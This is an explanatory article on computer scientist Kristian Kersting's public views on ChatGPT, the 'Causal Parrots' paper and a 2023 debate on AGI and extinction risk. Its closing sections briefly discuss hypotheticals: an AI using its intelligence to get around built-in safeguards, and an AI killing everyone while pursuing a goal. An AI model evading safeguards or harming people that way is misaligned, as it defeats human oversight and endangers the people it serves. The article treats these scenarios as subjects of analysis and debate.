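# Kristian Kersting on ChatGPT and the limits of large language models in the German media

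## Kersting's role in the German press and his first comments on ChatGPT

Kristian Kersting is a German computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt). He is one of the researchers German journalists ask about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and later systems. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Kersting has argued that such models lack many human abilities. He also rejects scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, but partly for other reasons.

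### Posts and research field

Kersting received his doctorate in Freiburg in 2006, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Fraunhofer institute, taught in Bonn and Dortmund, and moved to Darmstadt in 2017. His university home page, *Prof. Dr. Kristian Kersting, FAAAI, FEurAI, FAAIA, FELLIS*, gives 2019 as the start of his present chair. He has been founding co-director of hessian.AI, the state of Hesse's AI research centre, since 2020, and has headed a Darmstadt department of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) since 2022. In 2026 he became co-spokesperson of Reasonable Artificial Intelligence, a large research cluster that runs until 2032.

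His speciality predates large language models. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an international scientific society, made him a fellow in 2024 for his work on statistical relational AI and neurosymbolic learning, according to ProLOEWE's *Honoured*, a notice from Hesse's network of state-funded research projects. Statistical relational AI joins logic with probability. For example, a programmer might write a rule that a child of a parent with a certain gene variant carries the variant with probability one half. The rule applies to any family, and the program can combine it with other rules to calculate the odds for a particular grandchild. Neurosymbolic AI likewise combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit rules or logic.

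Researchers in both fields want machines that learn and also reason in steps a person can inspect. In *Vernünftige Künstliche Intelligenz*, the abstract of a public talk in Giessen, Kersting (2025) used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms to describe this goal as combining fast, intuitive "System 1" learning with slow, reflective "System 2" thinking. His judgements on ChatGPT fit this programme closely. He has spent two decades adding reasoning to learning systems, so he knows a good deal about what learning alone may leave out, but he also has a professional stake in concluding that something is missing. The research behind his judgements is therefore worth examining separately, especially the 2023 paper "Causal Parrots", which he co-wrote.

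### How his views reach the public

Kersting had a regular AI column in the Sunday newspaper Welt am Sonntag. In 2019, he, Christoph Lampert and Constantin Rothkopf published *Wie Maschinen lernen* ("How Machines Learn"), an introduction for readers without a background in mathematics. He also co-founded the KI-Klub, which brings AI researchers together with journalists and politicians. He lists coverage by the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Handelsblatt, the television news programme heute journal and many other outlets, but gives no dates.

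Another route to the press is the Science Media Center Germany (SMC), a non-profit that supplies journalists with statements and briefings from scientists. The last page of *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz* (2023), the transcript of one SMC briefing, describes the center's task as providing quick access to expert assessments, especially when new, ambivalent or disputed findings make headlines. The Wissenschafts-Pressekonferenz, an association of science journalists, had the idea for the SMC, and a funding commitment from the Klaus Tschira Foundation made it possible.

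At that briefing, on 1 December 2023, journalists joined a video call and typed in questions, which their colleagues could also see. Bastian Zimmermann, an SMC editor, put questions to four researchers for just under an hour. The SMC planned to put the recording online the same day and the transcript the following Monday, and it offered a machine-made transcript to anyone who needed one sooner. Such briefings allow a regional paper or a radio newsroom to quote a professor whom nobody there has interviewed. Many reports can draw on one briefing, so several articles with the same remark by Kersting may go back to a single statement.

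The SMC also publishes written comments with the experts' declarations of interest. One researcher disclosed on *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, an SMC page about language models and robots, that Google had paid a doctoral student during an internship. The editors warned in a note on the same page that a paper cited there had not yet been peer reviewed. A newspaper that reuses a quotation may omit such details.

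Kersting sat on a Science Media Center (SMC) panel well before ChatGPT existed, at a briefing on 17 March 2021 about AI research and its funding in Germany (Science Media Center, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2021). He returned on 25 August 2026 for a briefing on the future of language models (Science Media Center, *Große Sprachmodelle*, 2026). At a panel in December 2023, Zimmermann asked how journalists could spot important developments early. Kersting replied that AI was an established science and that learning about it took "a bit of sweat". He said that nobody would ask such a question about physics, and that people would accept that they had to read and talk to many researchers. He wanted journalists to have a network of experts they could call to ask privately whether a claim made sense.

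### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Henning Wachsmuth, a computational linguist in Hannover, described ChatGPT the same way in *How impressively ChatGPT works is still astonishing even to me*, an interview with the German research centre TRR 318. He said the system uses the preceding text as context and responds with the words most likely to follow.

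The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". During training, the model predicts each next token in real text and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal values to reduce the penalty. Over billions of passages, the model learns grammar and style, along with many facts, because facts help to predict text.

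Chatbots go through further training. At the December 2023 briefing, Marcus Liwicki, a machine-learning researcher at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, explained the main method, in which people look at the system's answers and indicate which they prefer, or where it should decline to answer.

None of these steps requires the program to check whether a sentence is true. Suppose a user asks about Klara Wendt, an invented botanist, and the model has begun its answer with "Klara Wendt died in the city of". The probabilities below are also invented, and each word or number counts as one token.

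| Text so far ends in | Token chosen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "died in the city of" | Berlin | 0.30 |
| "the city of Berlin" | in | 0.50 |
| "Berlin in" | 1874 | 0.04 |

At the first step, Vienna might have a probability of 0.20, Leipzig 0.15 and Munich 0.10, with another 0.25 spread over other places. Nearly all the probability is on city names because the model has learned what kind of word belongs there, but no single city stands out because it has learned nothing about Wendt. For Goethe, whose death in Weimar is mentioned in many texts, "Weimar" might get 0.97.

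The three chosen tokens together have a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent. The user sees only the sentence "Klara Wendt died in the city of Berlin in 1874", without these probabilities and in the same tone as a correct sentence about Goethe. "Berlin" is now part of the text from which the model predicts what follows, so the model may go on to add a Berlin cemetery and a Berlin university post.

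A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. Further training can make the model more likely to answer "I don't know", and a search tool can add a reliable document to the text from which the model predicts. Both reduce hallucinations but do not eliminate them. Larger models did not eliminate them either. GPT-4, a more capable successor to the first ChatGPT model, still invented facts and stated errors confidently when it came out in March 2023, according to *Everything you need to know about GPT-4*, although it had done better than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy.

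The fact that a language model is trained to predict the next token does not by itself show that it cannot understand anything. A network may come to do many things internally because they improve its predictions. For example, to continue "17 × 23 =" correctly for numbers that never appeared together in its training data, it has to carry out something like multiplication. How much of this happens, and whether any of it deserves to be called understanding, depends on the trained network and cannot be settled by describing its training.

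### The first comments on record

A limited search found no dated newspaper, radio or television comment by Kersting on ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2023, though he may have made some. It is therefore uncertain what he praised or criticised in those months, or how he first reacted to the 2023 open letters on AI risk.

Kersting's earliest dated comments on ChatGPT come from the SMC briefing of 1 December 2023, the day after the system's first birthday. He opened by joking that it still could not blow out a birthday candle, meaning that it did not yet cover a great many human abilities. In the same answer he granted that AI systems had made leaps that perhaps nobody had quite seen coming. These comments already contain both parts of his position, that AI has advanced and that it still has limits, but they are so general that they would be hard to prove wrong.

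Kersting said nothing about hallucination that day. At the Science Media Center, Liwicki warned the journalists that no machine-learning model is perfect and that they should always expect some of its output to be wrong. Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, made the sharpest criticism of ChatGPT's reasoning. He said that it could draw logical conclusions only to a very limited extent, and that people overrate it because they judge one another's intellect by how well they speak. Hoos added that Kersting had already pointed to some of the weaknesses, but until then Kersting had spoken only in general terms about the human abilities ChatGPT lacks, so it would be a mistake to credit him with the point about logic.

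### His stake in Aleph Alpha

In his closing statement at the same briefing, Kersting said that he believed in the new developments "also as an investor in Aleph Alpha", a German company that develops language models. He said he wanted to make this clear so that nobody would misunderstand him afterwards. He did not say how large his stake was. The Giessen abstract calls him a seed investor, meaning an early-stage investor. PyCon DE's *Kristian Kersting*, a speaker biography from a 2025 programming conference, says that he also runs a joint laboratory on safe and transparent generative AI at TU Darmstadt with Aleph Alpha Research.

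He made the disclosure openly, but more than 55 minutes into the session, and the transcript's list of speakers gives only his university post. A journalist who quoted his opening answer could easily have missed it.

The investment matters more for what he said about Europe than for his criticism of language models. It gives him no obvious motive to belittle the models in general, since Aleph Alpha's business depended on them. In the same closing statement, he called for a place in Europe to build open models in public hands, from which companies could derive closed ones, because making money becomes difficult if everything is open. He also asked the journalists to look less to America and more to Germany, and mentioned that hessian.AI was building German language models. An investor in a German supplier could gain from all of this. His investment is no reason to think the advice wrong, but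 a newspaper printing the advice should also have disclosed the investment.

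## The 2023 argument that language models repeat causal knowledge

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed criticism of language models that Kersting has co-written. It argues that language models can repeat what people have written about causes but cannot work out causes for themselves. Matej Zečević and Moritz Willig of TU Darmstadt share first authorship, and Devendra Singh Dhami and Kersting are the other two authors. The paper came out in August 2023, but the idea is older than ChatGPT. In *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022), the same four researchers had already asked how far large language models capture causal relations.

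The paper was partly a response to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had dismissed large models on social media as "castles in the air" because he saw no grasp of causality in them. The four authors wanted to know whether he was right, since the models do answer some causal questions correctly.

### Pearl's three levels and the altitude example

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association covers what one can predict from observation, such as whether a cold town is probably at high altitude. Intervention covers what happens when someone changes something. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Causal reasoning means answering questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Most current AI models stay at the level of association, according to Florian Busch, a Darmstadt doctoral student whom hessian.AI interviewed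 for *Climbing the Ladder of Causality*.

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables with an equation for each, stating how its causes produce it. Background variables stand for everything else that has an influence. Zečević and colleagues use altitude and temperature as an example. With invented numbers, altitude A in kilometres and temperature T in degrees Celsius, an SCM might be:

A = U₁
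T = 15 − 6A + U₂

The background variables U₁ and U₂ follow independent bell curves, U₁ with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and U₂ with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and keeps the rest, as *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes. Raising a town's altitude from 1 to 2 kilometres means setting A = 2, which lowers the expected temperature from 9 to 3 degrees. Heating the town to 15 degrees means setting T = 15, which leaves its altitude unchanged because no causal path leads from temperature to altitude.

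One can also use the model to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a thermometer at 1 kilometre shows 10 degrees. The equation gives 9, so U₂ must have been 1 that day. If the thermometer had been at 2 kilometres, it would have shown 15 − 12 + 1 = 4 degrees.

Now take a second model in which temperature causes altitude:

T = V₁
A = 2.35 − 0.15T + V₂

Let V₁ have an average of 9 and a variance of 10, and V₂ an average of 0 and a variance of 0.025, again with independent bell curves. This model produces the same pairs of altitude and temperature as the original, with the same frequencies, so nobody could tell the two apart from weather records, however many they had. The models differ only in the effects of interventions. In the reversed model, heating a town to 15 degrees lowers it to an average altitude of 100 metres.

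Elias Bareinboim and colleagues stated the general result in 2020 as the causal hierarchy theorem. Observed data do not uniquely settle causal questions without causal assumptions, though these can be modest. For example, a standard algorithm can recover the direction of causation from the data if the relation is linear and the background variables do not follow bell curves, but researchers have to assume that these conditions hold.

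### How a model could answer without causal reasoning

Zečević and colleagues argued that data may themselves contain causal assumptions. A system that only observes such data could then give causal answers, which the theorem seems to rule out however large the system is. For example, people measured temperatures on mountains, worked out the physics and wrote down that higher places are colder. Encyclopedias repeat the statement, and a language model trained on them learns that "yes" tends to follow the question of whether altitude affects temperature. This association between pieces of text is at the lowest of Pearl's levels, but it lets the model correctly answer a question about an intervention without an equation for temperature. The model will learn false causal statements in the same way, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

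To make this precise, the authors defined a meta SCM, a structural causal model whose variables encode causal facts about another such model. A model M₂ is meta with respect to another model M₁ if one can answer questions about interventions in M₁ from the observational distribution of M₂.

Their example starts from a real correlation of 0.791 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. Wealth probably raises both. In a simplified version, three fair coins stand for wealth, a taste for chocolate and some other influence on science. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and taste coins both land heads, and it has many laureates if the wealth and science coins both do. The probability of having many laureates is then 1/4 for all countries, but 1/2 for those that eat a lot of chocolate, because all of them are rich. If a government made everyone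 eat a lot of chocolate, its country's probability of having many laureates would still be 1/4.

The meta SCM for this case has a single variable, whose value is the causal diagram of the chocolate model. In that diagram, arrows run from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, but there is none between chocolate and laureates. Anyone who can look up the diagram and knows the base rate of 1/4 can answer the question about forced chocolate-eating without an experiment. But they must still combine the diagram with the base rate and apply the rule that no arrow means no effect. The example does not show whether a language model does this small piece of reasoning.

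The example proves that meta SCMs exist, but the authors only conjecture that language models depend on them. They suppose that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Proving this would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training text, showing that causal facts are the best answers by the training measure, and showing that models give those facts. The authors considered only the last step practical, so their experiments test only that.

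The authors make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they write that language models "cannot be causal". Neither the theorem nor the conjecture establishes this. The theorem applies where causal assumptions are missing, but text contains many such assumptions, as well as reports of experiments. The authors also write that a model is causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right causal fact, whatever the source of that fact. By that standard, a language model can be causal with respect to questions about altitude. They deny that it has "understanding", which they tie to learning from physical measurements and distinguish from mere "knowing". This use of the word is defensible but strict, since people too, as the authors concede, usually just recall that high places are cold.

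### What the four authors tested

Zečević and colleagues tested GPT-3 (a forerunner of the first ChatGPT model), Meta's OPT and Luminous (a model from Aleph Alpha, the company in which Kersting has invested). They later added GPT-4. One set of questions gave a chain of causes, such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", and asked whether A causes C. The chains had up to ten letters, and the statements were sometimes scrambled. Another set used real or invented words instead of letters. A third asked about everyday physics, for instance what we can infer about a table from a ball rolling off it.

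| Task, without worked examples | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of letters (20 questions) | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Chains of words (15 questions) | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |
| Everyday physics (36 questions) | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |

On the chains of letters, the three older models scored below the 75 per cent that a program always printing "yes" would have achieved. This was partly because they failed to answer in the expected form. OPT, for example, often just repeated the question. When the researchers put worked examples before each question, GPT-3 rose to 100 per cent, while Luminous and OPT rose to 75 and 80 per cent, largely by giving the same answer every time. The researchers argued that, with such examples, one can no longer tell whether a model understands the task or copies the procedure.

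GPT-4's scores are harder to fit into the argument. An earlier version of the paper was public before OpenAI trained GPT-4, and the authors suspected that their questions had ended up in its training data, though they said they could not prove it.

Another experiment required the models only to recall facts. The team asked about every pair of variables in six datasets with known causal diagrams, using five wordings, and counted the arrows that differed from the correct diagram. GPT-4 did no better overall than GPT-3. It averaged more errors than GPT-3 on a health dataset (6.2 against 4.0) but fewer on a driving dataset (1.6 against 2.6). GPT-3's diagrams also changed markedly with the wording of the questions.

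The scoring makes the models look worse than they were. Three of the five wordings ask only whether two things are causally related, so "yes" is correct in both directions. But the correct diagram has an arrow in only one direction, so the second "yes" counts as an error. On altitude and temperature, Luminous averaged 0.6 errors. Its detailed figures are consistent with it answering "yes" in both directions to the three general wordings and choosing the right direction in the other two, in which case all its answers would be correct.

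The most direct evidence for the conjecture came from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. The team turned its 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs into sentences, added reversed versions and answered each question by finding the most similar sentence. The database contained "smoking causes cancer", and this method got that link right in all five wordings of the question. Results improved on three of the six datasets, including the two for which the team had confirmed that the database held relevant facts. Looking up sentences can therefore produce correct causal answers, but the researchers built this lookup themselves, so the result doesn't establish whether language models do the same internally.

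Kersting and his colleagues saw evidence in favour of the conjecture but called the models underwhelming parrots, which failed to recite much of the knowledge expected of them. They advised against relying on language models alone for causal questions and suggested using them as a starting point for other methods.

### A bias that people and models share

A year later Kersting co-wrote *Chain Versus Common Cause* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, 2024), which was more favourable to the models. The study compared causal judgements by 323 people in the United States and Britain with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a newer version of Luminous. Some participants read that high interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation. Others read that defaults cause inflation and a separate effect, or only that defaults cause inflation. All rated how likely defaults were to lead to inflation.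 The cause of the defaults should not affect this rating.

People nevertheless gave the chain about 9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the version with two separate effects, and about 7 more than the version with defaults alone. The evidence for this bias is weak. The authors report Bayes factors of 0.71 and 0.86 for these differences, which are below one and so mean that the data fit "no difference" slightly better.

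The models averaged 67.6 for chains, 64.9 for two separate effects and 55.1 for the simple case. They came closest to people at settings that make the program pick less likely words more often. Since the bias appeared in every scenario, including one about aliens that nobody could know from experience, the authors suggested "a degree of causal principle abstraction" in the models. The models resembled people only partly, because people rated the version with two effects about the same as the simple case, whereas the models rated it almost 10 points higher. The result suggests that models absorb general patterns as well as single facts, but it does not contradict the parrot argument, since a model could also have picked up the preference for chains from the way people write.

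### Replies and later tests

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), by Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan, is the best-known evidence against the argument. It reported that language models scored highly on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, in which the task is to identify the cause. Zečević and colleagues replied that the models were given only the names of the quantities, not the measurements, so they could answer by recalling known facts. They also objected that some of the official answers are educated guesses, as with the pair made up of the time at which cows' milk was measured and the milk's protein content. Kıcıman and colleagues accepted correlated causal facts as a reasonable explanation of their results. High scores on this test are expected if language models repeat causal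 knowledge, so they cannot refute the argument.

A better test uses questions whose answers nobody has written down. Six of the word chains in the 2023 paper used invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 got all six right without worked examples. The paper lists its results on letters and physics as possibly contaminated, but not these. The general rule, "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z", appears in many texts, but a student who applies a textbook rule to a new case is reasoning. If general rules count as recited facts, the conjecture is compatible with almost any success and no longer sets a limit on what the models can do.

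*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a small result in the models' favour. Philosophers test theories of causation with neuron diagrams, which show cells that fire and excite or block one another. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 20 of 25 questions about interventions in nine such diagrams. In its correct answers, it kept everything before the intervention fixed, as people normally do. The prompts described the events and their timing in detail, so the model had to work through the causal structure but did not have to discover it.

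Language models have done worse at causal discovery. In Corr2Cause, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model is told which variables correlate and must work out which causal conclusions follow. Seventeen language models did little better than chance, according to the summary in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026). Extra training on such problems produced high scores, but these collapsed when the researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the text. Renaming a variable leaves the causal problem unchanged, so a model that had learned to solve it should still succeed. The same summary reports that even leading models scored significantly lower on CausalProbe-2024, a test built from news that they had not seen in training. These results are the best support for the parrot argument, but they come from models of 2023 and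 2024, and results on the much stronger systems of late 2026 would count for more.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes such failures with counterfactual questions to training data, which record what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. This is true of measurements but less true of text, in which people often discuss alternatives. Some researchers have treated the claim that language models are causal parrots as settled, though it is a conjecture. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), for example, wrote in *Causality for Large Language Models* that recent studies had "pointed out" that the models are causal parrots. *RAudit* (2026) more accurately describes a significant, continuing debate.

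### Kersting's public use of the argument

Searches of German sources found no interview or article in which Kersting presented the causal argument to a general audience. The searches were not exhaustive, so he may have done so. Zečević discussed the paper on the Causal Bandits Podcast, and Busch explained Pearl's levels for hessian.AI.

Kersting came closest to this argument at the Science Media Center briefing in August 2026, when he spoke of a great wish for "world models", meaning systems that represent how the world works, and for letting AI act in the real world. He did not say that language models lack causal reasoning. In a discussion of whether values can be written into a model, he warned against being too quick to call something impossible, because proving impossibility is harder than showing that something is possible. The same caution applies to the 2023 abstract he co-authored.

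## December 2023: general intelligence and extinction risk

Kersting's first known public comments on whether AI could endanger humanity date from December 2023. He based them mostly on grounds other than the "Causal Parrots" argument, which is about what language models can work out.

### His reaction to the open letters

Two open letters had put the subject in the news that year. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter calling on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported that the signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Center for AI Safety released the other letter, a single sentence, on 30 May (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its signatories, including the heads of OpenAI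 and Google DeepMind, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Kersting's earliest known reaction came at the Science Media Center briefing of 1 December 2023. He found it odd that Musk had wanted a six-month pause and that "after six months he suddenly has his own system". Musk's company xAI had presented its chatbot Grok the month before. Musk had not expected the pause to happen, according to the Fortune article *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023).

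This is a fair point about Musk, but it doesn't refute the letter's case for a pause, because a businessman who expects his rivals to carry on may build a competing system and still believe that everyone should stop. Other signatories had their own reasons. Holger Hoos, the Aachen professor on the same panel, said in the Humboldt Foundation interview *Europe must invest in AI* that he wanted to use the break to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules they needed. Kersting also said that governments could and should regulate AI, and he made his remark about Musk in that context.

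He did support two other open letters in 2023, both from LAION, a non-profit network that publishes open AI datasets and models. In April, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), which Hoos also supported, asked the European Parliament not to hold openly published models to rules meant for commercial services. It also called for public supercomputers for AI research. In September, Kersting backed *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), which called for regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

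### What he said was missing

The December briefing was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Journalists were asking about it because OpenAI had just dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, amid rumours of an algorithm called Q* that was supposedly better at certain mathematical problems. Kersting made four claims that a short quotation can easily run together:

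- Today's systems lack many human abilities.
- AGI is a long way off.
- Debate about AGI distracts from more urgent problems.
- Nobody should be allowed to build it.

On abilities, he began with the birthday candle that ChatGPT could not blow out. Asked later what was missing, he answered "a great deal" and named *Fingerspitzengefühl*, literally "feeling in the fingertips". The word usually means tact or a sure instinct, but he said he meant grasping objects and changing things in the world. He said roboticists have great respect for how hard grasping is. He also mentioned playing the cello and the violin, and stressed that a single system would have to do all of these things. People always laughed when he said the system could not bake a pizza, but he asked the journalists to think about it longer, because teaching a machine to do that is not at all easy.

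Mathematics impressed him less. He compared it to chess, which people had treated as a great test of machine intelligence until machines mastered it. He thought a program that solved equations would help researchers and engineers, but he did not consider this the essential thing. He refused to speculate about Q* because OpenAI had published only the name, and offered to talk about "Z*" instead.

Social norms interested him far more. He said the hard part was deciding who determines what the perfect world looks like. He also doubted that everything comes down to learning. A machine might have several centres, as he thought people do, with one system regulating another so that it need not drift off course. He did not explain how this would work, though it fits his long-standing interest in combining learning with other methods.

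Kersting's list of weaknesses did not include causal reasoning, although "Causal Parrots" had come out less than four months before, or poor logical reasoning, which was Hoos's criticism of ChatGPT. Most of his examples concern bodies and hands. They show that a chatbot is not a complete artificial human, but they are little evidence of how well a system without hands might do at science, programming or persuasion.

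Zimmermann, the moderator, passed on a journalist's question about whether an AI might lack *Fingerspitzengefühl* entirely and still be superior to people in many intellectual fields. Kersting replied that one could certainly imagine various gradations, and then turned to the definition of AGI. He had said earlier that AGI should not be defined only by comparison with humans, since other systems might do things differently. But he did not say whether an AI like the one in the question was possible, or how far off it might be.

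### His definition of AGI and the argument from logic

The definition of AGI that Kersting said he knew from his reading works like a game in which someone thinks of one task after another and the system solves them all. He concluded that AGI in this sense cannot exist, because many questions have no single right answer and logic shows that some things may be true or false without our ever finding the proof.

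Kersting named no theorem, but Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, fits the description. Take any set of axioms that a computer could list, that contains no contradiction and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers for which the axioms prove

G ↔ "there is no proof of G from these axioms".

Suppose G had a proof. A proof is finite and can be checked step by step, so the axioms would also prove that this proof exists. But from G they would prove that it does not exist, which is a contradiction. So G has no proof, and since this is exactly what G states, G is true. Adding G to the axioms does not help, because the longer list has its own unprovable statement.

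Therefore, no machine that works from such a list can settle every question in arithmetic, and no system can solve every task. But mathematicians who work from the same axioms cannot prove G either. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human insight escapes this limit, but Kersting did not make that argument. People have never settled by intelligence alone how everyone should live, so his point about questions without a single right answer also applies to them.

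Kersting seems to have recognised this, because he immediately turned to a weaker definition, under which AGI can do every task that a human can do, perhaps even the most intelligent human. He gave no proof that AGI in this sense is impossible, and offered only the ban on cloning against it. The argument from logic therefore has almost no bearing on extinction risk. A system could be dangerous without being able to answer every question in mathematics, just as a chess program can beat the world champion without playing perfectly.

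Kersting's best-known forecast also depends on the definition of AGI. In his closing statement, where he also disclosed his investment in Aleph Alpha, he said that "by the very big definition" he would not see AGI in his lifetime. If he meant a system that solves any task, the forecast follows from his claim moments earlier that such a system is impossible. His opening answer could more easily turn out wrong. He said he did not expect AGI "in the sense in which it is normally discussed" in the foreseeable future because the tasks were far too difficult, though he did expect a great many advances. He gave no year or probability, so it is hard to say what would count against him. Quoting only his words about his lifetime would make the forecast sound more definite than it was.

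### The comparison with cloning

Kersting thought people in Germany were not allowed to build AGI in any case. He said cloning is illegal there and it makes no difference whether someone clones biologically or with silicon circuits. He called this his premise and said he would like to know how lawyers saw it.

The comparison with cloning is weak as a reading of current law. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to create a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus or a person, living or dead. Software has no genetic information, and a program that could do everything people can do would not have to copy any particular person. The comparison works better as a moral argument that some things are wrong to make even if they are useful, but Kersting did not say what makes cloning wrong or whether the same reason applies to a machine.

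He did not want to stop all research in the area. He found AGI exciting as a utopian goal because it leads researchers to ask what intelligence is, and he thought the answers could help psychiatry, psychology and economics. But he ruled out trying to build AGI, or at least achieving it. This is hard to reconcile with the LAION letter of September 2023, since a ban on building AGI would restrict the technology itself, however people used it.

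The cloning argument also does not depend on extinction risk, since someone certain that AGI would be harmless could accept it. Such a ban, if it worked, would reduce any danger from AGI, but the argument is not evidence of how large that danger is.

### The exchange with Hoos

Hoos thought AGI was dangerous, so he said early in the briefing that research aimed at creating it "should be banned. Full stop." He agreed with Kersting that AGI was still a long way off. But he thought that hardly anyone would still rule out a sudden leap after the surprise of ChatGPT, and that society was not remotely ready to handle AGI responsibly.

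When journalists asked how a ban would work, Hoos took up Kersting's comparison with human cloning. He said that nobody in Germany could get public funding or a job at a public institution to clone humans, and that the country could treat research aimed at AGI the same way. He rejected Altman's suggestion that nobody quite knows what AGI is, saying people could agree to define it as AI that matches or exceeds humans across the whole intellectual range.

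He then said that inequality might grow, because the owner of a robot that could do every factory job would need hardly any workers. Many people might also lose much of their sense of purpose, he said, even if everyone could live comfortably without work. He saw no technical reason for progress to stop at the human level, and if it went further, he would worry a great deal about losing control. Engineers could build in safeguards, but a system's intelligence would help it get around them.

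Hoos compared the risk from AGI to that of an asteroid strike, which he said people should take seriously before they find an asteroid that will hit in three years. The comparison addresses the claim that AGI is far off, since a distant danger may still need long preparation, but it does not show that the danger is real. Hoos later acknowledged that the two risks differ, because nobody thinks the probability of an asteroid strike is zero, while one might argue on philosophical grounds that the probability of AGI is zero.

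Kersting accepted that people have to think about asteroids, but replied that they do not give an asteroid strike the same weight in debate as climate change. In his view, the open letters had led people to discuss a possible AGI as though it mattered just as much. He was a little afraid that this was happening more and more as a distraction or smokescreen. He said he would rather work on current problems than discuss what happens "when an AGI from an asteroid lands on Earth". He also said that he was partly playing the opposing side to keep the discussion going, so the joke may overstate his actual view.

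The complaint was familiar by then. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four AI experts whose research the March letter cited had expressed concern about the letter. Zimmermann had opened the briefing by recalling a common objection to the letters, that vague talk of the future hid biased systems, poor conditions for the people who label training data and the market power of a few companies. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had answered this objection in May, writing in a thread that NPR (2023) quoted, "Societies can manage multiple risks at once." He thought that looking only at present harms and ignoring them were equally reckless.

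Kersting gave no evidence that the debate had taken money or attention away from other problems, and such an effect would be difficult to measure. Even if it had, that would be a reason to divide attention differently, but it would not make extinction less likely. Another of his reasons for distrusting the debate also has no bearing on how likely extinction is. He traced the idea of AGI to technological posthumanism, the hope of moving humans into a new form of existence, and asked who would be allowed into "this new paradise". That is a good question for people who hold this hope, but many who worry about AGI, including Hoos, do not argue from it.

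Hoos then agreed with much of what Kersting had said about priorities. He said that worrying about asteroids was no excuse for neglecting climate change, and that there were far more urgent problems than AGI. As an example, he said that generative AI could already be used to manipulate the 2024 elections, in which he expected some two billion people to vote. But he was glad that NASA had people working on asteroids, and he thought it wise for some AI researchers to work on the risks of AGI, as long as the subject did not dominate public debate.

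By the end, Hoos and Kersting held similar views, so calling one an alarmist and the other a sceptic would have been misleading. Both thought AGI was distant, put present problems first, favoured regulation and did not want anyone to build AGI. Hoos would have banned research directed at AGI because of the danger, while Kersting objected to the finished system because he saw it as a kind of clone.

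### Why a lack of understanding does not make a system safe

Kersting gave no estimate of extinction risk that day and did not call extinction impossible, but he did think AGI was far off. If AGI is decades away and nothing short of it could wipe out humanity, the risk in the next few years is very small. Either assumption could be wrong.

The abilities Kersting says AI lacks matter only if a catastrophe would require them. The loss of control that Hoos feared would take planning, skill with computers and perhaps a talent for persuading people, but not the ability to play the cello. The best argument for the pizza example is that AI systems depend on people to run power stations and replace broken machines, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working. That makes a lasting takeover harder to imagine, but it would not prevent a disaster that also disabled the AI.

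The lack of social norms may even make matters worse. Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist from Tübingen on the same panel, mentioned a familiar scenario in which an AI told to find a remedy for lung cancer starts killing everyone, because without people there is no lung cancer. She dismissed this as science fiction and could not see how it would work. But the AI in the scenario is extremely capable and does not understand what people would find acceptable. If capable systems lack social norms, as Kersting thought, that is a reason for more caution.

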